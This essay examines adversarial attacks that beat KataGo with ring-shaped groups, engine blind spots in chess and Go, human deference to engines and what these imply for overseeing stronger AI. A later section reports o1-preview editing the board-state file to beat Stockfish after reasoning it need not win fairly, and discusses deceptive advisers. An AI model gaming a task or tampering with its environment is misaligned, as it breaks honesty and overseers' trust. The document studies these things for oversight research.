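In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. KataGo's network processed the board in layers, and in each layer most information could travel only from a point to its neighbours. Under that limit, the easiest way to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of three from the right and has one liberty of its own passes four to the left.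 This works for a line of stones or a branching group, where every path ends. In a ring, the total can keep going round and include the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties, counted twice, would appear to have eight and so seem to be in no immediate danger.

Wu tested this by editing positions to break the ring while keeping the other features of the fight, and KataGo's evaluation became sensible again. Wang and Gleave's team got a similar result by swapping the colour of a single stone. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that his account was broadly right. He thinks the network never learned a better method because large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. One appears in a top professional game every few years and usually makes the Go news.

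### The program that found it

Professionals and amateurs had been studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack in 2022. They found it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program started from random play and trained against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

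The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked only when KataGo ran with little or no search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again, and this time it found the ring.

The new attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet it settled at novice level after playing over 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the team beat it.

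Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked bot on the server KGS, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. The method also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Weaker amateurs have tried it too, and a contributor to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a middling club-level player who reported success.

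Professionals had little chance of discovering this attack by studying with KataGo. The attacker first gives up most of the board, and nobody following an engine's suggestions would reach these positions, which KataGo evaluates as hopeless for the attacker. Players did know of other flaws. Some engines mishandled ladders, a pattern of repeated threats taught to beginners, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). One of Wang's colleagues had also constructed a position that fooled KataGo, which inspired the team's project. People therefore had some idea where to look, but a program worked out how to exploit a suspected weakness to win nearly every game.

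### Repairs that did not hold

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent several hours picking positions with rings from the attacker's games and adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties. KataGo then started about 0.08 percent of its practice games from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent.

The original attacker soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against the network of May 2023. But the researchers could train it further against each new network, and its wins came back. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give these results for attacks that used a ring:

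| KataGo network | Training on ring positions | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 65,536 | 56% |

The later increases show that new attackers could beat every repaired version of KataGo. The one that beat the May 2024 network needed only 9 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Because each network faced a different attacker, the increases don't show that KataGo got worse.

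Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, in which they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The final version was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games against the original KataGo. A fresh attacker that had not been through the earlier rounds won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

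To a person, the rings in these attacks look much alike, and an amateur can defend against any of them almost every time. Wu explains in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that KataGo's training on one ring doesn't carry over to the next because rings differ in size, in how many liberties each group has, in whether the inner group can survive, and in much else. These features combine in an enormous number of ways, and an attacker needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo hasn't learned. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but KataGo encounters plenty of them when it plays itself.

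Tseng and colleagues found another trick that doesn't involve a ring. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to take one back. It can't, because the superko rule forbids a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. The trick beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more. According to Wu, the exact version of the superko rule almost never affects a game, and switching versions doesn't change the network's evaluation of these positions.

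In 2026 KataGo switched to a transformer, a type of network in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. The Go review service AI Sensei reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in *Transformers are here*. The change may not remove the weakness, even though Wu's explanation for it depends on information passing between neighbours. Tseng and colleagues had already trained a transformer that won two of three games against professionals, and an attacker using a ring beat it 78 percent of the time at 65,536 visits. Their network had far less training than KataGo's, so the result may not carry over. Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's new networks against a freshly trained attacker, so for now it is safer to assume that some kind of ring still works.

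### A problem from 1713

Wu had already tried training KataGo on positions supplied by people, with better results. *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. It involves huge groups racing to capture each other, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. Thomas Redecker, who co-wrote a detailed analysis of the problem, had pointed out that all the modern engines failed at it.

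In a 2019 post for the trading firm Jane Street, Wu describes training KataGo on the problem for a week. About 70 percent of its practice games started from positions in the problem. One sixth of these started from the original position, and most of the rest from positions in people's attempted solutions. Wu didn't give KataGo people's judgments about which moves were best or who was winning.

KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, including an especially strange one that it found only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in the human analysis and three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo's line had White winning by 1 or 2. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but Wu noted that KataGo was still overconfident or underconfident in some variations.

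People knew the engines were wrong here and supplied positions to train on, but KataGo found most of the answers itself. This repair probably went better because one problem is much easier to cover than every possible ring.

### Losing by half a point

A computer can prove the right move in some Go endgames. Asmaul Husna and Martin Müller used such positions to test KataGo in *Analysing KataGo*. Late in a game, safe stones often divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another. Their solver works out each area completely, calculates how much a move there is worth, and combines the results to find perfect play for the whole board.

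Husna and Müller began with 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so any real mistake loses the game. KataGo, with a strong network and 100 visits, found a winning move in about 16 of the 22. The researchers then let the solver play out some of the puzzles and used positions that arose during play to start matches between KataGo and the solver. KataGo, at 500 visits, kept the win in 90.8 percent of matches. In a second, easier set of positions, it always kept the win.

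More search didn't reliably help. In one puzzle, KataGo settled on a losing move after 25,600 visits and never gave the only winning move even a 40 percent chance. In another, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one with more search. Its estimates for good and bad moves were so close that the choice was partly luck.

These puzzles are artificially tight, and in most real games a half-point slip doesn't change the winner. Still, the 90.8 percent figure shows that KataGo makes mistakes in positions with few moves left, where one might expect a superhuman engine to be perfect. Husna and Müller didn't test any people, so the figure can't show that professionals would do better.

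### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines are known to misjudge fortresses, which are drawn positions where the defender often has much less material but the attacker can't break through. For example, a locked chain of pawns may keep out the attacker's king and pieces, or the defender may be able to guard the only entry point forever. Edwards's dark-square blockade, which his engines scored as a pawn up for White, was a mild case.

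Engines misjudge fortresses because the attacker can shuffle pieces back and forth without losing any. Every line the engine examines therefore ends with the attacker still far ahead in material. The fifty-move rule eventually makes the game a draw, but a search that starts just after a pawn move has to go 100 half-moves deep to reach that draw.

In a game described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish evaluated one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3, normally a near-certain win, for more than 100 moves. Leela was using a transformer network, and according to the paper, these networks recognise such patterns better than conventional engines do.

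Stockfish does better when it can calculate the result. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested it on versions of a puzzle named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, in which White draws with a king and pawns against several extra black pieces, most of them trapped behind locked pawns. Stockfish did better when there were few lines to calculate or when the draw came from stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move. It had more trouble when the only sign of a draw was that neither side could make progress.

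Other errors disappear with enough search. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force a win. The engine first put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White forces checkmate in 30 half-moves. Stockfish found the checkmate only at a nominal depth of 37 because its search is selective.

These tests used engines from 2024 or earlier. Stockfish 19 learned from positions scored by a Leela network, so it may have acquired some of Leela's skill with fortresses, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

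### Who catches the errors

A player who always defers to the engine would have missed nearly all of these errors.

Exposing KataGo's endgame mistakes required a proof. Someone who copied KataGo's moves in those matches would have lost about one in eleven games they could have won, without learning which move was the mistake. A player can use a proof without trusting their own judgment, by deferring to the solver. Similar solvers can prove whether a group of stones survives by examining only the part of the board that affects it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* analyses 83 problems solved this way. But no solver can handle a whole board in the middle of a game, which is when the ring attack takes place.

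A second engine can reveal an error if it was built differently enough. Someone watching the fortress game with Stockfish alone would have spent more than 100 moves expecting Stockfish to win. Someone who also ran Leela would probably have seen the two disagree and had to decide which to believe. In Go, Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another program with a similar design, and all of them misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did, so a player who compared their evaluations would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

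An engine's evaluations can also be inconsistent. Swapping the colours of all the pieces in a chess position, along with the sides of the board and the player to move, shouldn't change who stands better, and neither should playing a forced move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies tests like these to Leela and Stockfish and gives examples where Leela fails. Such tests can reveal an error even when nobody knows the correct evaluation. A player who defers to the engine would have no reason to run them, but a program could do so automatically. The tests would still miss any error that the engine makes consistently.

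Players can catch some errors by letting the engine run longer. When KataGo's opening library for the small 9-by-9 board received a much larger update in 2026, most of the main lines kept their evaluations, but some sidelines changed a great deal, according to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026). More time also helps with some rings of stones. Of ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. But Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

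The attacker could find the ring attack because it was trained only to win and did not defer to KataGo's evaluations. A player who deferred to them could not have discovered the attack, because it begins with moves that KataGo scores as bad. That player could have learned about it only by losing to someone who used it.

People found the remaining errors because they knew the type of position. Redecker knew that engines failed at the 1713 problem, and Edwards knew that a blockade can make an extra pawn worthless. A player who always deferred to the engine would have ignored such knowledge. But to find an error, a person must also suspect that the engine is wrong. Professionals understood rings but had used KataGo for three years without noticing that it misjudged such positions.

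Now that players know about rings, checking for them takes little effort. Someone who otherwise follows KataGo but counts the liberties of every large ring by hand will need to do so in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand. A novice playing alone would have a fair chance of saving a threatened ring. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same novice would save it if KataGo were showing a 99 percent chance of winning and recommending a move elsewhere.

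## When the engine's best move is not a person's best choice

An engine rates a move by what follows if both sides play strongly. Its top move can therefore be wrong for a person who won't find the follow-up moves, or whose opponent won't find the best replies.

Suppose a chess player has two options. The first wins by force, but only if she finds five difficult moves in a row, and any slip lets her opponent draw. If she has an 80 percent chance of finding each move, she finds all five about 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). Her expected score is then 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.66 points. The second option keeps a clear advantage but has no forced win. If she wins three out of four such positions and draws the rest, her expected score is about 0.88 points. The engine will recommend the first move, which is correct by the engine's standard but lowers her expected score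 by about a fifth of a point.

A person's best move also depends on the opponent's weaknesses. Lantz compares this to poker, where nobody can exploit a perfect strategy, but it wins less from a drunk tourist than a strategy aimed at his mistakes. He was surprised that this could apply to Go, which has a correct solution that doesn't depend on who is playing.

### Three games in Seoul

Shin Jin-seo faced this problem when he played KataGo at a television studio in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He took Black with two handicap stones, and KataGo received half a point of komi. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper report *South Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026).

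Shin chose the two stones himself. In the Busan Ilbo interview *Not That I Beat AI* (Kim Eun-young, 2026), he said the challenge had felt like a wall, though he gained confidence as he prepared.

Shin lost the first game badly. On move 3, KataGo approached one of his corner stones from an unusually long distance. Nate Morse told Lantz that, by Shin's own account, Shin took this to mean KataGo would play moves designed to exploit him rather than the best moves. He became too defensive, then felt he had to make up for it and dived into the centre to start a fight. Morse says that a player who fights the AI has already lost.

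The Yangcheng Evening News gives a psychological reason why people avoid fighting an engine. When an engine starts a fight, or leaves a group of its stones in apparent danger, a human opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready. That belief affects the opponent's nerves and choice of moves even if the engine has no answer. A player can therefore defer to an engine without seeing its evaluation, as Kasparov may have done when he resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue.

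To leave KataGo less room to catch up, Shin opened the second game with the flying knife, a long, complicated corner sequence that fills a large part of the board. This worked, but KataGo recovered ground in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that for a while he thought he was losing. He calmed himself, found the right move and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

The third game had no fierce fighting in the middle, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *World's Top Go Player Comes Back to Beat KataGo* (2026). The two sides mostly competed for territory, and Shin won by 11.5 points. He told Kim, presumably about this game, that he had felt sure of winning before move 100 because the territories seemed unlikely to change much.

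### Choosing which engine moves to copy

After the match, Shin said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI (Edaily, *I Played My Own Go Rather Than Imitate AI*, 2026). The report describes his two wins as a return to his own style after the first defeat. Shin also told Kim that AI is something to understand rather than imitate.

The second game complicates this account, because Shin had learned the flying knife from KataGo. Morse says Shin played the whole corner perfectly from memory, although other professionals still make mistakes in it. Shin copied the engine there, but he chose that sequence for his own reason, to use up space while he was ahead.

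Morse thinks KataGo went along with the flying knife because the complications should have been too hard for a weaker player. Nothing in the program accounts for an opponent who has memorised the answers. This explanation works only if KataGo was allowing for a weaker opponent, which it doesn't normally do.

KataGo has a mode for handicap games. Its training includes games in which one side searches far more positions than the other, for example 800 against 50. The stronger side learns to play aggressive moves that would be unsound against an equal, because the weaker side searches too little to find the refutation. When KataGo gives handicap stones in this mode, it plays as if it had such an advantage in search.

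According to Morse, the organisers had turned some of these features down. He believes that with the full handicap mode, KataGo would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin and might have won. He can't explain KataGo's strange third move in the first game, which looked like a product of handicap mode and would be extremely rare without it.

So KataGo's best move also depended on its opponent. When an engine is eighteen points behind and evaluates its moves against perfect replies, every move loses, and it may choose between them on differences that hardly matter to a person. To win, it has to choose the moves that a person is most likely to answer badly.

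### Paying for a simpler game

Shin gave up points on purpose in the third game. His two-stone handicap was worth about 18.5 points at the start and he won by 11.5, so he lost about 7 points to KataGo. The game lasted 221 moves (Seoul Shinmun, *Shin Jin-seo's Dramatic Comeback Against KataGo*, 2026), so he lost an average of about 0.06 points on each of his roughly 110 moves. In the second game he lost about 14 points.

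Morse saw no clear mistakes by Shin in the third game. Shin usually took small losses on purpose, to settle part of the board and leave himself fewer hard decisions later. An engine that scores each move separately would mark many of these moves down. But Shin needed to win by only half a point, so he could give up points from his 18-point advantage, and he still had most of it at the end.

The strategy also suited the difference between their skills. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading, which is working out sequences of moves, in all three games. KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might see two quite different lines, one leaving him ahead by 7 points and the other by 9, without being able to tell which was better. Simplifying the game reduced the number of these judgments he had to make while still letting him use his reading. But nobody has tested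 whether Shin was the better reader, and most people would assume KataGo was.

Morse points out that 7 points is about the value of playing first. Taken literally, the third game's result suggests that Shin could have held KataGo to a close result with no head start except playing first without komi. Morse calls that idea absurd and doesn't really believe it. One reason to agree with him is that Shin could give up points for safety only because he had a lead. In an even game, he would have had to accept complications. Shin told Kim that an even game is still out of reach and that a person can hardly hold out even with his best play.

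Circular groups, KataGo's best-known weakness, played no part in the match. Morse also distinguishes Shin's practical choices from cases where Shin thinks the engine is wrong. In commentaries on his world championship games, Shin has sometimes named KataGo's recommendation, called it an error and given the move he considered correct. In those cases he disagreed with the engine's evaluation, whereas when he simplified a winning position, he could fully accept the evaluation and still play a different move.

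### How much the match can show

Before the match, there was good reason to expect KataGo to win at a two-stone handicap. Morse estimates that the engine FineArt wins about 90 percent of its online games at the same handicap, and only slightly fewer against the very best players. When a professional wins, the margin is usually 0.5 or 1.5 points, and rarely as much as 3.5.

If Shin's chance had been 10 percent in each game, he would have won at least two out of three about 3 percent of the time. His real chance under the Seoul terms was therefore probably higher than 10 percent, but three games are too few to show how much higher. A player with a 30 percent chance in each game would win such a match more than one time in five.

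The terms also differed. The games against FineArt are casual, and both sides get a minute per move, while Shin had five hours and a prize of 250 million won, plus a car. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, says that the organisers meant the stones and the extra time to make the chances roughly equal. A two-to-one result fits that aim, but it would fit many others almost as well. Because Shin had a slower clock, was rested and prepared, and faced a KataGo with weaker handicap settings, we can't tell how much of the result was due to his strength rather than the conditions.

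Another set of games in 2026 went much worse for the human side. An event called BlueSpot held an open test on 14 April in which professionals played an AI, with a new handicap after each game and cash incentives. In *Code Name*, a forum thread, xela (2026) collected the results:

| Handicap stones | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

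By Morse's figures, five stones are worth roughly 60 points at the start, more than three times what Shin received. Yet the professionals lost two of the three games at that handicap. They had five minutes each, plus three periods of 30 seconds, so they had little chance to do what Shin did in Seoul. Xela could not find the players' names, and seven games are too few to establish the right handicap. Still, the contrast suggests that a head start helps a person much less when they have little time to protect it.

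Another contributor to the thread recalled a saying, probably by the 20th-century master Go Seigen, that against God he would be unsure of the result with two handicap stones, confident with three and willing to bet his life with four. This evidence suggests that a professional playing quickly could not be sure of winning even with four.

The Seoul sponsors want to hold an annual match against that year's top-ranked player. Morse has heard that next year's match may keep the two stones but turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it calculate during the human's turns. If both conditions changed and Shin lost, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

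### Second-best moves in chess

Grandmasters have a different reason to avoid the engine's first choice. Their opponents have studied it, and two well-prepared players often draw. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, for example, drew all 12 slow games of their 2018 world championship match.

At the 2024 Candidates, the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez opening with a move that engines had long considered flawed. Peter Leko, who was commentating, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. In another game at the tournament, Nakamura chose a slightly inferior branch of a main opening because players had studied it much less, but he only drew. TechSpot quotes the chess writer Peter Doggers as saying that players gave up on getting a clear advantage from the opening about five years ago and are now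 "going for surprises."

In an invented example, a surprise move lowers a player's expected score by 0.04 points if the opponent finds the right replies and raises it by 0.10 points otherwise. The move helps on average if the opponent finds those replies less than about 71 percent of the time (0.10 divided by 0.14). Once the move has appeared in a public game, the next opponent will have looked up the answer, so players need a supply of such moves. They use engines to find ones that are only slightly bad.

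Two games picked because they were striking can't show how often this works. Praggnanandhaa might have won with a normal move as well.

### Engines that allow for human mistakes

An engine can also exploit human mistakes. Leela's developers have trained networks to play without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and bots running them play anyone on Lichess. Grandmasters have lost fast games to the version that starts without a knight. Every move in such a position loses against a perfect opponent, so the ordinary evaluation does little to help choose one. The engine does better by keeping pieces on the board and making the position difficult for its opponent than by playing the moves that would lose most slowly to another engine. As in the BlueSpot games, short time limits help the engine.

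To choose moves this way, a player or an engine needs an estimate of what people will do. Maia, which McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), provides one. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in a narrow rating band, with bands from about 1100 to 1900. Maia has a network like Leela's, but they trained it to predict the move a person made, even if that move was a mistake. It plays without searching ahead because the researchers found that search made the predictions worse.

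Each version of Maia predicts about half of the moves made by players near its own level, well above the share that Stockfish or Leela predicts. That is a good score because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. In the example of the surprise move, Maia could provide the missing estimate of how likely an opponent of a certain strength is to find the right reply. It would be less useful to Praggnanandhaa, whose opponents are far stronger than the players Maia learned from.

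In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) built engines to play alongside a weaker partner. They used Maia as the partner and tested two kinds of team chess. In the first, a coin toss before each turn decides which teammate moves, and the two can't communicate. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker partner decides which knight to move and where. The opposing team paired a standard Leela-style engine with the same kind of weak partner.

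A brilliant move can hurt the team under the coin-toss rule. Suppose it works only if the team finds three more exact moves, and that the strong engine would always find each one but the weak partner would find each only half the time. Since the two are equally likely to make any given move, the team finds each one 75 percent of the time and all three only 42 percent of the time. A quieter move that leaves several good continuations would be better for this team, even though the engine would be right to reject it if it were playing alone.

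The researchers built three engines designed to be suitable partners. The first included the weak player's likely moves in its search, the second used a network trained on games played in such teams, and the third looked a short distance ahead and chose the move with the best expected result given how the other players tend to move. All three outperformed the standard engine in the team games, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. Both sides had equally weak partners, so the difference had to come from how the strong engines dealt with weak players, whether by protecting their own teammate from mistakes or by leading the other team's weak player into them.

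The weak partners in these tests were programs, so the results apply to people only to the extent that Maia makes the same mistakes they do. A human partner would also notice over several games what the engine was doing and might adapt to it, which Maia can't do. In hand and brain, for example, a person who hears "knight" can try to work out which knight move led the engine to name that piece.

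## What the two games suggest about overseeing stronger AI

A correspondence player with an engine has much the same job as someone who oversees an AI system. Both check a system's output and can correct or reject it. The player gets recommendations from a program that plays better than he does, has days to examine each one, and must make the final decision. If people in that position add almost nothing, people who supervise strong AI systems in other fields may too.

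### The case that the games are a preview

Edwards, the 32nd correspondence champion, subtitled *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* "A harbinger for other endeavors". He expects accountants, financial consultants, doctors, artists, lawyers and taxi drivers to see their professions come under stress within a decade, because most professions have tools like those that changed his game. He thinks that if correspondence chess becomes irrelevant, the others will soon follow.

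He is a credible witness to how fast it happened. In 2017 he could still beat the Russian champion by out-researching him, and six years later strong events were ending without a win. But he spends almost the whole paper on chess and doesn't examine how closely the other jobs resemble it. A chess player usually still draws after slightly improving on his engine's moves, whereas even a small correction to a machine's diagnosis may help a patient.

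*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay based mostly on the ideas of the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, divides the history of a field into periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform machines. In the cyborg period, teams of people and machines outperform either alone. In the AI period, machines do about as well without people, whose contribution is "negligible to negative". The essay puts chess and Go in the AI period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, in the human period. Programming and alignment research have changed since 2023.

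Kulveit's main concern is the middle, or "cyborg", period, when teams can do more than people could before and people still have a say in what the teams do. Kulveit therefore expects the most important work on reducing AI risks to happen during such periods, and warns that it may be too late to change course afterwards.

One reader asked for clear evidence that people are negligible in chess, since a person can always play the engine's move and so shouldn't make a team worse. A comment under the essay suggests a test that avoids having to prove that people add nothing, which is to ask how to divide a $1,000 budget for a task between human labour and AI. In the cyborg period, both get a share, even if the price of one changes tenfold. In the AI period, the whole budget should go to AI, because moving a dollar to people makes the result worse. Human input can do harm if it is worse than the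 machine's in 99.9 percent of cases and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions.

Chess probably meets this test, since a faster computer almost certainly adds more strength than a human partner does. But the test measures only performance, and according to the same comment, people who tell a system what they want remain a valuable part of it even in the AI period. Nobody has to tell Stockfish what counts as winning, so chess can't show whether people would keep that role elsewhere.

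Vazquez Nuñez, the Go teacher whose students used engines in practice games, draws the darker conclusion that people will hand over their part in an activity to an AI that is only passably good at it, without being paid or forced to. Because the students felt in control, they didn't notice what they were giving up. Collins (2026) quotes the argument approvingly in *We will happily disempower ourselves* and says it reminds him of many of his own students.

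The Go school is good evidence that people will defer to an engine without money at stake, since the league had no prizes. It is weaker evidence that they will do so without pressure, because some students were afraid of looking incompetent. The students also gave up only practice at a hobby, which is much less serious than giving up control of something important. A worker with a deadline would have more to lose by deferring, but also more reason to do it.

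### How a reviewer comes to approve everything

Each decision to defer can be reasonable even if the habit makes oversight useless. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, 5 of which are wrong. She studies every one and catches 4 of the 5, but she also rejects 2 percent of the good ones, or about 20. She makes about 21 mistakes in total. A colleague who approves everything without looking makes only 5, so a manager who counts mistakes would rate the colleague as the better reviewer.

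The reviewer can see from her record that only 4 of her 24 rejections were right, so whenever she feels like objecting, the odds are five to one that she is wrong. If she always defers for that reason, she catches no errors, and the company pays for a review that can't change any decision. She also stops practising, and after a year she might be able to catch only 2 of the 5 errors, which would make deferring look even more sensible.

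The games support the first half of this account better than the second. Chess players largely stopped disputing their engines, for good reasons. But the best of them did not get worse, and Go professionals improved, at least in the opening. Tournaments probably explain much of this, because they regularly force players to play without a machine and see how well they do. The reviewer in the example is never tested this way, and the students at the Go school had found a way to avoid it.

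Her employer could create one by slipping known errors into her work and measuring how many she catches. This would keep her in practice, but only for kinds of error somebody already knows about. Before 2022, an examiner testing KataGo's users this way would not have thought to include a ring.

### When there is no final score

Chess and Go have fixed rules and end in a result that both players accept, so a player who overrules the engine too often finds out by losing games. But a lawyer who accepts an AI's wording for a contract may not learn for years whether it was good, and other lawyers may disagree about what counts as good.

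KataGo's users had a clear result at the end of every game and still took three years to learn about its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones. People overseeing AI without such results would probably need longer to find a similar flaw.

The final score also let AlphaZero learn without human teachers. Where no such score exists, developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their output, and people may misjudge output they don't understand. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human teacher.

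They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then answered new questions, and they trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the gap that the larger model recovers despite its weak teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

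Suppose the teacher solves 30 percent of the problems, the student solves 50 percent, and the same student would have solved 80 percent after training on correct answers. The student has recovered 20 of the 50 percentage points between 30 and 80, or 40 percent of the gap.

In one task, the models had to give the first move of the solution to chess puzzles from Lichess. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, the recovered share fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose, often passing 50 percent for the largest students.

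In chess, a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, through two intermediate models up to the largest. This chain recovered more of the gap than having the small model teach the largest directly. But in preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned some of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be too easy in one respect. The large models' training data already included plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks, and a superhuman system's knowledge may be harder to draw out. The models are also three years old, and they are language models, not engines. Still, the puzzles show that a task with perfectly clear answers can be hard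 to teach when the teacher is much weaker than the student and doesn't know the answers.

### Advisers who might lie

Stockfish has one known aim, and misleading its user wouldn't help it. Other AI systems have more ways to reach a goal. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes a study in which researchers told language models to beat Stockfish, and some of the models cheated, including by getting help from Stockfish itself. In a losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" (quoted in Schneier on Security), and then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces. The researchers could follow this because they had given the models a place to write down their reasoning.

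An adviser can be dangerous without being deceptive, as KataGo was when it showed a 99 percent chance of winning in positions it was about to lose. But a deceptive adviser can choose which decisions to get wrong. If the 5 bad recommendations in the earlier example were honest mistakes, some would probably be trivial. An adviser trying to do damage would save them for the most important decisions, or for the ones the reviewer was least likely to check.

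Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, tried this with people. A weak player faced a chess program and could consult three stronger players in an online chat. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose, and he didn't know which was which.

In the first game, Alex, the weak player, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, while the advisers were as strong as 1500 or 1600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated that the program they were playing against was 1200 to 1300. With a gap of about 400 points, Alex should have scored about 9 percent of the possible points on his own. He won in two and a half hours, but at the end he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

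That liar had given mostly good advice, planning to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he got the chance. When Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move, the liar thought it was the best move available. He made up a warning that the queen would get trapped, and Alex chose a quieter move. Engine analysis after the game showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped, so the liar had accidentally saved Alex from Zane's mistake. Later, Zane found a pawn advance that would have simplified to a winning position, but it gave up material and everyone was too suspicious to try it.

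Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of working out who was lying. He believed he had played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, and he found it much easier to compare the suggestions than to come up with moves himself. Many hopes for overseeing stronger AI depend on judging an answer being easier than finding one.

In the second game the skill gap was wider and the result was worse. Max, who was new to chess, had advisers rated about 1900 and played Black against a program officially rated 1400. He sometimes misunderstood chess notation. On move 22, with time running short, a dishonest adviser suggested taking a rook with the knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook immediately. White captured his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later.

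Max said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He was right but lost anyway, unlike Alex, who had trusted the wrong person. Max had neither the time nor the skill to check the advice. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions that way.

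Two games can't establish how often this happens, and Zane never organised a third. Komodo's poor play also helped Alex. But the second game points to a plausible problem. An honest expert has an advantage over a liar because the expert can prove a point, but only to a listener who can follow the moves.

### Cheap mistakes and second opinions

A chess player who wrongly trusts an engine may lose a game. In other fields, wrongly trusting an AI may do much more damage, and when it does, overruling the AI is worthwhile even if the person is right much less often.

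Suppose each good recommendation the reviewer rejects wastes one hour, and each bad one she catches saves 999 hours. Her rejections save time overall if she is right in more than one disagreement out of a thousand. Her 20 wrong rejections waste 20 hours, and her 4 correct ones save nearly 4,000. The colleague who approves everything makes fewer mistakes but does far more harm. High stakes are therefore a good reason not to copy the chess players' habit of deferring.

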